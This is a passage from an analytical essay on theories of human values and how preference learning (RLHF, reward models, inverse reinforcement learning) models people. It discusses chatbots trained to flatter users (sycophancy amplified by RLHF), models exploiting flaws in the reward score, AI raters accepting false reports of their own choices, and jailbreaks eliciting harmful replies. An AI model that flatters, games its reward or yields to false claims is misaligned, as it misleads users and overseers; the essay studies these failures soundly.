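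Habits still exist outside the laboratory, and time pressure seems to reveal them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave habitual responses when forced to answer quickly and goal-directed ones when they had more time. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed slips of action and concluded that habitual responses come to mind whatever a person's goals are, though people can also use them to pursue those goals. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, found that people who relied more on planning while learning were later more sensitive to a reward losing its value.

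If all three kinds of control affect what people do, something has to combine them. In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) describes a common method, in which researchers add up the scores that the three give each action and convert the totals into probabilities of choosing it. She uses this to explain how people respond to a runaway trolley heading for five workers. A large man on a footbridge would stop it if he fell on the track. People are much less willing to push him than to drop him through a trapdoor with a switch, although the result is the same. Crockett suggests that being punished in childhood for pushing people has left the act with a low stored value, and that expecting screams and gore triggers a reflex against acting. She also describes a reflexive tendency to break off a line of thought when it reaches something unpleasant. If the woman dreads tomorrow's meeting, she might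 stop planning just before she concludes that she should go to sleep.

In this framework, "value" means expected reward, which is not the same as what matters to someone. What matters to her could be the outcomes she would choose by planning, the stored scores behind her habits, or whatever her body treats as rewarding. Even what her body treats as rewarding can change abruptly. *Reward Bases* recounts an experiment with rats that had learned to associate a lever with an unpleasant salt solution. After injections that mimicked severe salt deprivation, they approached that lever immediately, though they had never enjoyed the salt. The simple learning rule above cannot produce this result.

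The framework explains how the woman could want both to stop and to carry on, but not which part of her a designer should serve. Philosophers might disagree about whether the reluctance to push the man is a moral value or a habit left over from childhood. Crockett leaves open whether models of decision-making can inform ethics.

### Prediction and the living body

Supporters of predictive processing think that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its predictions. How far an error changes a prediction depends on how reliable the brain estimates the prediction and the sensory signal to be. If it expects a room to be 20 °C, gets a signal of 24 °C and gives the expectation three times as much weight as the signal, it settles on 21 °C. It can also remove an error by changing the world, so in this theory someone reaches for a cup partly by predicting the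 feeling of holding it.

The most ambitious version, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward signal. Creatures act to make their sensations match their predictions, and evolution and learning have given them predictions that keep them alive, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. To value something is to have a deep expectation of it that resists revision, and to act so that it comes true. Some supporters link pleasure to removing errors faster than expected. On that view, a short video is a nearly ideal source of pleasure because it raises a small question and answers it within seconds, whereas a good night's sleep offers nothing comparable while she is still awake.

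Critics used to ask why, if brains avoid surprise, people don't spend their lives in dark, silent rooms. The usual answer is that people expect food, light and company, so the dark room would soon surprise them. The harder problem is explaining how expecting differs from wanting. A man who has been in pain for years expects to wake up in pain tomorrow but doesn't want to. A supporter can say the man also has a deeper expectation of a body free from pain. But nobody would pick that expectation as the one that shows what he wants unless they already knew what he wanted.

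Enactivists look for value in life itself. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, set out the enactive approach, which describes thinking as something a living body does in its surroundings. In one of Thompson's examples, a bacterium swims towards sugar. Sugar is food only for a creature that needs it to keep going, so its value lies in the relation between the two. An enactivist would study the woman together with the bed, the dark room and the phone, and might say that her habit of watching has become a pattern that sustains itself through all of them. Moving the charger to the kitchen would change the pattern without changing her beliefs about sleep.

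That advice may well work, but explaining why an organism values sugar is far from explaining what people care about most. A hunger striker values something enough to damage the body that is supposed to be the source of all value. Enactivists reply that people also have social identities to maintain, but that explains values mostly through social identity, with little role for biology.

### No hidden store

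These models all assume that an observer could in principle find something about a person that exists before anyone asks. Research on constructed preferences casts doubt on this. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Nearly three-quarters of the 173 students put a higher price on the risky bet every time they chose the safe one. Asking for a price apparently drew their attention to the amounts they could win. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and found the same pattern. If the students had a preference before they were asked, both questions should have revealed the same one.

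Nick Chater takes this much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). In his view, there are no hidden beliefs and motives beneath conscious thought, and the brain improvises an answer whenever a person needs one. Readers can argue about why Anna Karenina threw herself under the train, but there is no fact about it beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks the same holds for real people's explanations of themselves. His argument relies heavily on evidence from vision. People think they see a whole page of text clearly, but they don't notice when a computer tracks their eyes and replaces everything except the dozen or so letters around where they are looking. The detail seems to be there because it appears whenever they look for it. Chater argues that motives likewise seem to have been there all along because people can produce one whenever somebody asks.

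He had also helped run an experiment in which people bid money to avoid electric shocks. Their bids depended strongly on how painful other recent shocks had been and how much cash they had just received, but not on their overall wealth. Johansson and his colleagues, whose card trick led people to defend faces they had rejected, later found that people who fell for the trick tended to prefer those faces when they chose again, which suggests that explaining a preference can create it.

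Chater would say that the friend's question had no true answer. On his account, the woman watched one clip, then another, and the next morning made up a view of the night. She had no secret wish for company or for escape from the meeting. This undermines premise 2, because it leaves no deeper wants for the designers to overlook. It does not help the video service much either, since the service's log records preferences that the feed helped to create.

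But people are more consistent than pure improvisers should be. In the housing study by Morris and colleagues, a single set of weights predicted a person's choices well enough to match what the person said about them. Chater explains this consistency by precedent, since each improvised answer leaves a trace that shapes the next. The explanation is plausible, but a lifetime of traces that steer a person's choices and that the person cannot list is close to what other psychologists mean by the unconscious. Chater does have good grounds to deny that the unconscious contains finished motives in sentence form.

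Inconsistent answers are also compatible with stored values. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* attributes the inconsistency to several decision systems that process information differently and take control at different times. If so, the students had more than one stored valuation of the bets, and the question determined which they used. Answers should change with the question whether valuations are stored or improvised. But if someone asks the same question in the same setting a year later, stored valuations should produce the same answer, while an improvised one should recur only as far as the person's choices in between have reinforced it.

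### Alignment researchers who begin with the brain

Some people in AI safety centre their work on mechanisms of this kind. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into the field, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, about 96% of the brain's volume, includes the cortex and starts life with almost no learned content. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate drives and sends signals that mark the current thought or situation as good or bad. The steering subsystem has no concept of a video app, but if clips of friendly faces trigger an inborn social response, the learning subsystem comes to treat the thought of opening the app as attractive. For Byrnes, a person's goals are learned thoughts that have been marked in this way, and anyone who wants to know where they came from should study the drives.

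Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. Its main claim is that reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it, rather than giving people a goal to maximise. In their example, a baby happens to taste juice, and this reinforces the impulse to reach for juice when it is in sight. Over the years, such impulses grow into many "shards" of value, each active in particular contexts. The woman would have one shard that is active in bed with a phone in her hand and another at her desk the next day, and neither would be her real self. The theory fits her case, perhaps too easily, since Pope and Turner stated it informally and one can invent a shard for any behaviour after the fact.

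Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, borrows from Byrnes and from shard theory but disagrees with both about what human values are. He thinks they are mainly linguistic concepts, such as fairness or loyalty, which people absorb from their culture. In his view, basic drives matter most when people are hungry or in danger. When life is comfortable, these drives leave people a great deal of freedom, and people decide how to act by asking themselves what they should do and following the answer their culture has taught them. Reward then attaches to the concepts and can spread to others that people often mention alongside them, which is how Millidge explains propaganda.

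This contradicts much of premise 2. If Millidge is right, low-level reward kept the woman watching, but what she values is closer to what she said in the morning. Language models, which learn from what people write, would also be well placed to acquire human values. Much like Smolensky, he thinks these concepts exist in the brain as overlapping numerical patterns, and he expects them to be inconsistent, so he does not return to the Cartesian picture. His account has trouble accommodating a toddler who loves her father before she has a word for it. He also hopes that machines could follow the values people profess without having the drives that pull people away from them, which assumes that those drives are not part of what people value.

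*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) is closer to Byrnes's view. It divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, it uses seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified in deep regions of the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Seeking, which drives exploration, would be the obvious candidate to explain the pull of the next clip.

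Sarma and Hay want an AI system that learns from human behaviour to start with these seven emotional systems as rough initial assumptions about what people value, so that it needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They do not claim that the seven cover everything people value. They also hope that conflicts between people will look smaller at this level. If one friend wants Indian food and another Italian, but the first really wants spice and the second noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit both. They suggest testing the idea by inferring goals separately from videos of people and videos of other mammals, then comparing the results. Not everyone agrees that emotions come in such distinct circuits, and their formula relies entirely on its other two parts to explain how people get from these seven systems to valuing, say, a fair trial.

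These researchers are counterexamples to premise 1 as a claim about technologists in general. None of them models a person as a unified reasoner with explicit wants, and all try to explain how values arise from processes that people cannot observe in themselves. But their proposals are mostly speculative, as Millidge says of his own, and concern the design of future systems, so they do not count against premise 3.

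The models also call for different evidence, so an engineer who chooses what to measure has in effect chosen among them:

| Model | Where values lie | What would count as evidence of them |
|---|---|---|
| Rational chooser | A stable ranking of outcomes | Consistent choices |
| Resource-rational analysis | The same ranking, behind mental shortcuts | Choices, with a separate measure of effort |
| Dual-process theory | Left open, though many readers choose reflection | On that reading, what people endorse when they have time to think |
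| Reinforcement learning | Planned outcomes, stored values or basic rewards | Behaviour after a reward loses its worth |
| Predictive processing | Deep expectations about one's own state | What people act to restore when something disturbs it |
| Enactive views | The relation between a living body and its surroundings | How activity changes with the setting |
| Chater | Nowhere until a question or choice comes up | None of a hidden value, only a record of past answers |
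| Byrnes | Learned thoughts that innate drives have marked as good | The drives and the person's learning history |
| Shard theory | Many impulses, each tied to a context | Which wants appear in which situations |
| Millidge | Concepts learned from language and culture | What people say and write about values |
| Sarma and Hay | Mammalian emotions, extended by thought and culture | Goals that people share with other mammals |

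## The model of the person in preference learning

Chatbot developers mostly model people as rational choosers who sometimes make mistakes, though few would defend this as psychology. The model is part of a formula that turns people's comparisons into a training signal, so a fair test of the critique's first premise must examine what the formula assumes about the people making those comparisons.

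### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the method that chatbot developers later adapted. It was meant for tasks such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, where it is hard to write a formula for a good attempt but people can recognise a better one. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better of the two. A neural network learned to predict their picks, and the program practised until its attempts scored well with that network. The backflip took about an hour of human feedback.

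Developers train chatbots with a form of preference learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Fitting the reward model takes a choice model, meaning an assumed rule that links the scores to what raters do. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater picks A is

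P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A scores 1 higher, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and this rises to 88% for a lead of 2 and 98% for a lead of 4. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

To fit the scores, developers give the network a penalty for each comparison, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked reply A, the penalty is 0.31 when the network scored A one point higher than the other reply, and 1.31 when it scored A one point lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, points out that only differences between scores matter. Adding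 5 to every score would therefore change nothing. The scores predict which reply raters would choose, but they don't measure whether either reply is good.

### What the rule assumes about the rater

The Bradley-Terry rule makes three assumptions about the person who chooses:

- Each option has one score, which sums up everything the person likes and dislikes about it.
- The scores stay the same from one comparison to the next, whatever the person's mood and however much time they have.
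- People make errors, but the errors become rarer as the gap between the scores grows.

Researchers can test the first assumption. It implies that if raters pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they will pick A over C 88% of the time. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A contradicts the assumption.

Christiano and colleagues had to relax the third assumption. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so the researchers assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Contractors could also say they couldn't compare two clips, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data. The network still scored both clips, so it ranked pairs that a person had declined to rank.

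The contractors spent three to five seconds on the average comparison. That seems long enough to compare two-second clips of a robot, but it may not be long enough to compare two pieces of advice about a marriage.

Engineers know that the rule is rough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls it a "useful approximation of human preferences that often works well". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters judge under time pressure and may prefer a longer reply because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident reply that is wrong. These warnings come close to premise 2 of the critique, but the formula has no term for the effects they describe.

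### A rater in two frames of mind

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and a rater has to choose between a flattering reply and a frank one. She answers such questions quickly 60% of the time, and then prefers the flattering reply with probability 0.9. She reflects 40% of the time, and then prefers it with probability 0.2. Over many comparisons, she picks the flattering reply at a rate of

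0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

The score gap that predicts this rate is the natural logarithm of 0.62 divided by 0.38, or 0.49. Her quick and her reflective answers would give very different gaps if developers could separate them:

| Answers used | Rate of choosing flattery | Score of flattering reply minus frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers only | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Reflective answers only | 0.20 | −1.39 |
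| All answers together | 0.62 | +0.49 |

The pooled gap doesn't describe her in either frame of mind. It would fit a different rater with a steady, mild taste for flattery, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two raters from these answers alone. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.49 more precise.

The frank reply would score higher if she answered quickly less than about 43% of the time. Paying raters by the hour instead of by the item might therefore change what the chatbot learns to say, even though nobody's values had changed.

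Training can then make a reply with a slightly higher score almost certain. In the standard solution, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by exp(score gap ÷ penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, a chatbot that was equally likely to give either reply before training would flatter 99% of the time afterwards, although the rater chose flattery only 62% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out more generally when training amplifies raters' bias towards agreement.

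The arithmetic shows that the single score is decided by counting answers, so her quick answers count as much as her slow ones, though nobody decided that they should. Her reflective answers aren't necessarily the right ones, because people who reflect can talk themselves out of a sound reaction, as Wilson's students may have done with their posters.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't given to the reward model. This includes who the rater is, which instructions they had, and the mental quirks that make people look irrational, so the rater's frame of mind would count too. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on answers affected by hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average rate at which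 it beats the others. The proof assumes that the model can give each option any score and that every pair comes up equally often.

This can lead the model to score one reply above another that the rater usually prefers. Suppose she also compares both replies with a rambling one, and makes no mistakes. When she answers quickly, she ranks the flattering reply first, the frank one second and the rambling one last. When she reflects, she ranks the frank reply first, the rambling one second and the flattering one last. The flattering reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. The frank reply beats the flattering one only 40% of the time but always beats the rambling one, for an average of 70%. So the model scores the frank reply highest, even though she usually picks the flattering one over it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among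 the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head. In this case the failure favours her reflective view. If the developers removed the rambling reply, the flattering one would score highest again.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer reading about something other than grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which barely helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. One person's frames of mind could differ in the same way. A rater might find flattery slightly pleasant when in a hurry but be appalled by it on reflection.

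They propose having the reward model give each reply a range of possible scores. They tried this on a real dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others whether they avoided harm. The new model detected where the two standards conflicted. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, and when the researchers made the model cautious about replies with a wide range of scores, it was much less likely to favour the harmful replies that jailbreaks produce. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise treats the Bradley-Terry rule as a special case of models that give each reply a distribution of scores. Engineers can therefore represent a person who is undecided. They could see from a wide range that raters are divided about the flattering reply, but somebody would still have to decide which answers to act on.

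### Are the answers preferences at all?

The rater in the example has a stable view in each frame of mind, but real raters may have no view until someone asks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One rater had scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

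Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the ratings of the greeting as "non-attitudes", answers from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers in 1964, after finding that many people who heard the same political question months apart answered almost at random. The Kanye West ratings look more like constructed preferences, since the answer gave the rater real considerations to weigh. Of 44 cases in which a rater scored identical content at least 15 points apart, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because these cases were selected for their inconsistency, the figures don't estimate how common either kind is overall.

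In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The analysis of consistency used only three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. Of the paired ratings, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the scale, because a rater who puts nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

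Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better noise models might account for the inconsistency, but they think an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. Inattention might also explain the inconsistency, but raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons probably do reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

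In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated Johansson's card trick with chatbot replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply, which was factually wrong, as "specific and accurate".

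Wu takes this result as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences. But the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary rating site would already have recorded it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against raters' explanations than against their choices. It even supports the engineers' decision to train on choices, because a developer who relied on the written reasons would have learned from praise for the wrong reply. A stronger reason to doubt the choices is that Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

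Bad labels do more damage on some pairs of replies than on others. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of its labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which supports engineers' expectation that errors average out. Reversing 30% did far more harm when Wu reversed the labels on the closest pairs, where the better reply was least obvious. A rater's quick and reflective answers may well differ most often on pairs like these.

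### What alignment papers take values to be

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Andrew Smart, Abeba Birhane and four colleagues, August 2026) examines how researchers treat values, based on 13 questions about each of 94 papers on value alignment. It reports that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for them, and 87% use utility maximisation. 9% treat principles as the basis of values, and 91% do not specify whose values they discuss.

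The last figure has at least one partial exception. In a 2022 paper that the review quotes, OpenAI researchers wrote that they had aligned a model to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to human values more broadly.

Preferences may be less dominant than the sample suggests. Smart and his colleagues started from four influential papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. Papers that cite the founding work on preference learning tend to use preference learning. Smart and his colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into that method, so it would be expected in most of the sample. Work by researchers who approach values another way was less likely to be included, as was anything written in the last two years.

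The readers also disagreed with each other on several questions. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but Cohen's kappa for that question was only 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 on whether values are preferences or principles and 0.37 on utility maximisation. The readers agreed just 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the review's finding that 53% of papers treat them as fixed carries little weight.

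The review is good evidence that influential alignment papers substitute preferences for values without much discussion, but none of its 13 questions covers whether a paper assumes that people are aware of their own values. Researchers may infer preferences from behaviour, rather than asking people about themselves, precisely because they don't trust the answers.

### Preferences without reasons

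In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors make a philosophical case against the preferentist approach, which they divide into four claims. The first is that people act roughly so as to satisfy preferences that a utility function can represent. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility. The third is that an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible, and the fourth is that it is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences. They say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these claims.

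Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism of the first claim applies directly to the rater. Researchers often assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real errors are often systematic. For example, rewording a question can change people's answers.

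Suppose the rater's reflective answers express what she values, so that the flattering reply is worth 1.39 less to her than the frank one. A noisily rational model with any positive β then predicts that she will choose flattery less than half the time. If she chooses it 62% of the time, fitting the model to her choices will give flattery a higher value than frankness, even though she values it less.

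Researchers could add a list of known biases to the model, but the list would never be complete. They could also have a system learn people's biases and preferences together, but many combinations of the two would explain the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to start from resource rationality, which treats shortcuts as a sensible use of limited time, and to give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. A developer could try this with little extra work by recording how long each rater took to answer.

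They also argue that a preference cannot capture a value, because it records that someone ranked one option above another but not why. Sometimes a person has no ranking to record. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy where they face a serious risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom might find that neither option is better, yet the two aren't equally good. A single score cannot represent this, and the robot experiment likewise could not use pairs that a contractor couldn't compare.

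They propose instead to model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs those standards against each other where that is possible, and then decides. On this account, the rater might judge each reply's honesty and kindness the same way in both frames of mind, but give kindness more weight when she is in a hurry. A system that had learned her standards separately could better predict her choices about new kinds of reply.

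Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want engineers to add the concepts and reasons people use when deciding what to do, whereas Mommaerts and Stein complain that engineers already pay too much attention to what people can put into words. The three stages look a little like the thinking that Ryle mocked, in which a person consults a standard before every act. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people need not go through the stages each time, because they can store the results as habits, and that reasons may justify an action without having caused it.

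### AI raters and written constitutions

Developers now often replace human raters with AI models, which are cheaper and faster. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge which of two replies is less harmful. Developers then fit a reward model to those judgements in much the usual way, and it still gives each reply one score.

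The standard that the rater applies can change. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 distinguishes a user's immediate request from their deeper goals, and treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Judging by considered preference in this way would favour the frank reply in the business-plan example. A company can therefore write instructions that treat people as divided and sometimes short-sighted. The AI rater still has to guess what a person would endorse on reflection. It may do so without any real person having reflected, and it could guess wrong.

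The writers of a constitution also have to put what matters into sentences, at the conceptual level, whereas a human rater comparing replies can prefer one without being able to say why. Anyone who believes that most values are implicit therefore has more reason to object to a constitution than to comparisons. The objection is weaker than it was against expert systems, because a language model interprets the sentences using patterns from a vast amount of text, so the writers don't have to define every word.

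AI raters have weaknesses too. Wu told 15 models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the reply they had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some apparently relied on their own written reasons, because DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 1.5% of the time when it had given reasons, but 52% of the time when Wu had it choose without giving any. When Wu told the models that the other reply was much better, a typical model gave in about nine times out of ten. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Ghafouri and colleagues add that constitutions and AI judges ultimately depend on human judgements, so the question of whether those judgements measure anything stable applies to them too.

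### Is the model Cartesian?

Preference learning assumes neither self-transparency nor intellectualism, the two main parts of the critique's Cartesian model. The rater never has to say what she values or why she chose a reply, and Christiano and colleagues designed the method for goals that people can recognise but not specify. The formula is also the same however long she thought before choosing.

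Preference learning can also capture the effects of non-conscious or subconceptual processing, because a reward model can pick up any regularity in the choices, including ones that no rater could name. For example, the reward models that Wu trained on the original labels tended to give longer replies slightly higher scores, although raters asked for their reasons would probably have talked about quality. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings, but a reward model trained on their choices, with the positions as input, would have given the right-most pair the highest score.

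The Bradley-Terry rule would have recorded position as something the shoppers wanted, because it treats everything that consistently moves a person's choices as preference. The method therefore includes non-conscious influences, and critics who say that engineers ignore them are wrong in this case. A better objection is that it combines these influences with all the others and can't be used to determine which of them the person would want to count.

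Standard preference learning keeps the unity of the Cartesian picture. It gives each reply one fixed score, which describes a chooser who has a single settled view and sometimes makes mistakes. Developers usually pool the answers of many raters, so this chooser may not match any actual person. For standard preference learning, the word "unified" in premise 1 is therefore right, but "reasoners" and "explicit, stateable" are wrong.

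Some engineers would say that even treating a person's preferences as unified is harmless, because they use the score only to summarise many answers, much as a teacher uses an average mark without believing that a pupil has one fixed ability. This defence is reasonable for much of what chatbots do. If one reply gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong, raters will mostly choose the correct one whether or not they are in a hurry, so pooling their answers does no harm. The defence is weaker when quick and reflective answers conflict, because developers train the chatbot to maximise the score, and it can learn to exploit any flaw in how the score combines those answers. Developers could measure how often the answers diverge by giving raters some of the same pairs twice, once under time pressure and once with no time limit.

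## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

A rater at least knows that somebody wants a judgement, but the video service mostly has a log of what the woman did. Anyone who wants to learn her values from that log has to reason backwards from her behaviour. Researchers call the formal version of this task inverse reinforcement learning. It means finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour, rather than starting with a reward and finding behaviour that earns a lot of it, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

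Some engineers use the method only to make a robot copy an expert, such as a helicopter pilot. As long as the robot lands the helicopter, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward matches what the pilot cares about. But that match is very important when the aim is to find out what someone wants.

To infer values from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three most common models. The first assumes that people always do what is best according to their own values. The second assumes noisy rationality, as preference learning does. The third assumes that people pursue reward while keeping their behaviour as random as they can. Skalse and Abate call all three very simple compared with real people, and cite evidence of detectable differences between human data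 and data the models generate.

### Four readings of one log

Suppose that, according to the log, when a video ends the woman watches the next one 90% of the time and otherwise goes to sleep. If she is a noisily rational chooser, the Bradley-Terry rule applies, with worth in place of scores. Under that assumption, a probability of 0.9 means that the next video is worth ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2, more to her than sleep.

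If she acts purely from habit, she would keep watching nine times in ten whatever the video was worth, so we can't infer its worth from the log. If she tends to pick the worse option, with the same amount of noise, the video is worth 2.2 less than sleep, rather than 2.2 more.

That last reading is implausible, but a plausible one also favours sleep. Suppose habit keeps her watching in 85 of every 100 cases, and she decides the other 15 with ordinary noisy rationality. The log contains 90 videos, so she chose the video in only 5 of those 15 cases. Her log-odds of choosing the video over sleep are therefore ln(1/3 ÷ 2/3), or about −0.7.

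| Assumed decision process | Worth of next video minus worth of sleep |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice with ordinary rationality | +2.2 |
| Pure habit | No implication |
| Noisy choice of the worse option | −2.2 |
| Habit 85% of the time, ordinary noisy choice otherwise | −0.7 |

All four rows of the table predict the 90% equally well. With another year of logs, the service could measure the figure more precisely, perhaps as 89%, but would have no more reason to favour one row over the others.

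### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward, which stands for what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer has to work out both the reward and the planner from the behaviour alone.

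Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For any reward, one can define a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. More data could not help, because the proof already allows the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

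Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Given a reward and a planner, a very short program can work out the behaviour, by applying one to the other. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
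2. Given the behaviour, a very short program can construct some absurd pairs that fit it. These are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
3. Given any fitting pair, a very short program can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest. The behaviour stays the same, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
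4. A sensible account also has to say how strong each of the person's biases is, and in which situations. It is therefore probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

Step 2 uses three absurd pairs, which correspond to the readings of the woman's log that treat her as all habit, all reason or all perversity. In the first, she wants nothing and just does what she does. In the second, she is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else. In the third, she hates everything she does and perfectly pursues what she hates. An economist who reads her preferences straight off her choices assumes something close to the second. That assumption is often useful, but its simplicity is not evidence that it is true.

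Step 4 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They support it by pointing to how much detail a sensible account needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need figures like these for every bias. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. But most of the conclusion holds without step 4, because even if the sensible account were as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

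Changing the programming language doesn't solve the problem. A program's length depends on the language, so somebody could design one in which the right account of the woman is a single character, but they would already have to know the right account to do so. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

People regularly work out what others want despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions not learned from observation about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. A friend who hears about the woman's night assumes that sleep is good for her and that late-night habits are strong, and so reaches a sensible conclusion about what she wants. Any system that infers values also needs some such assumptions, and noisy rationality is one of them.

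### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that the distortion can be large in the worst case but tends to be small in ordinary cases.

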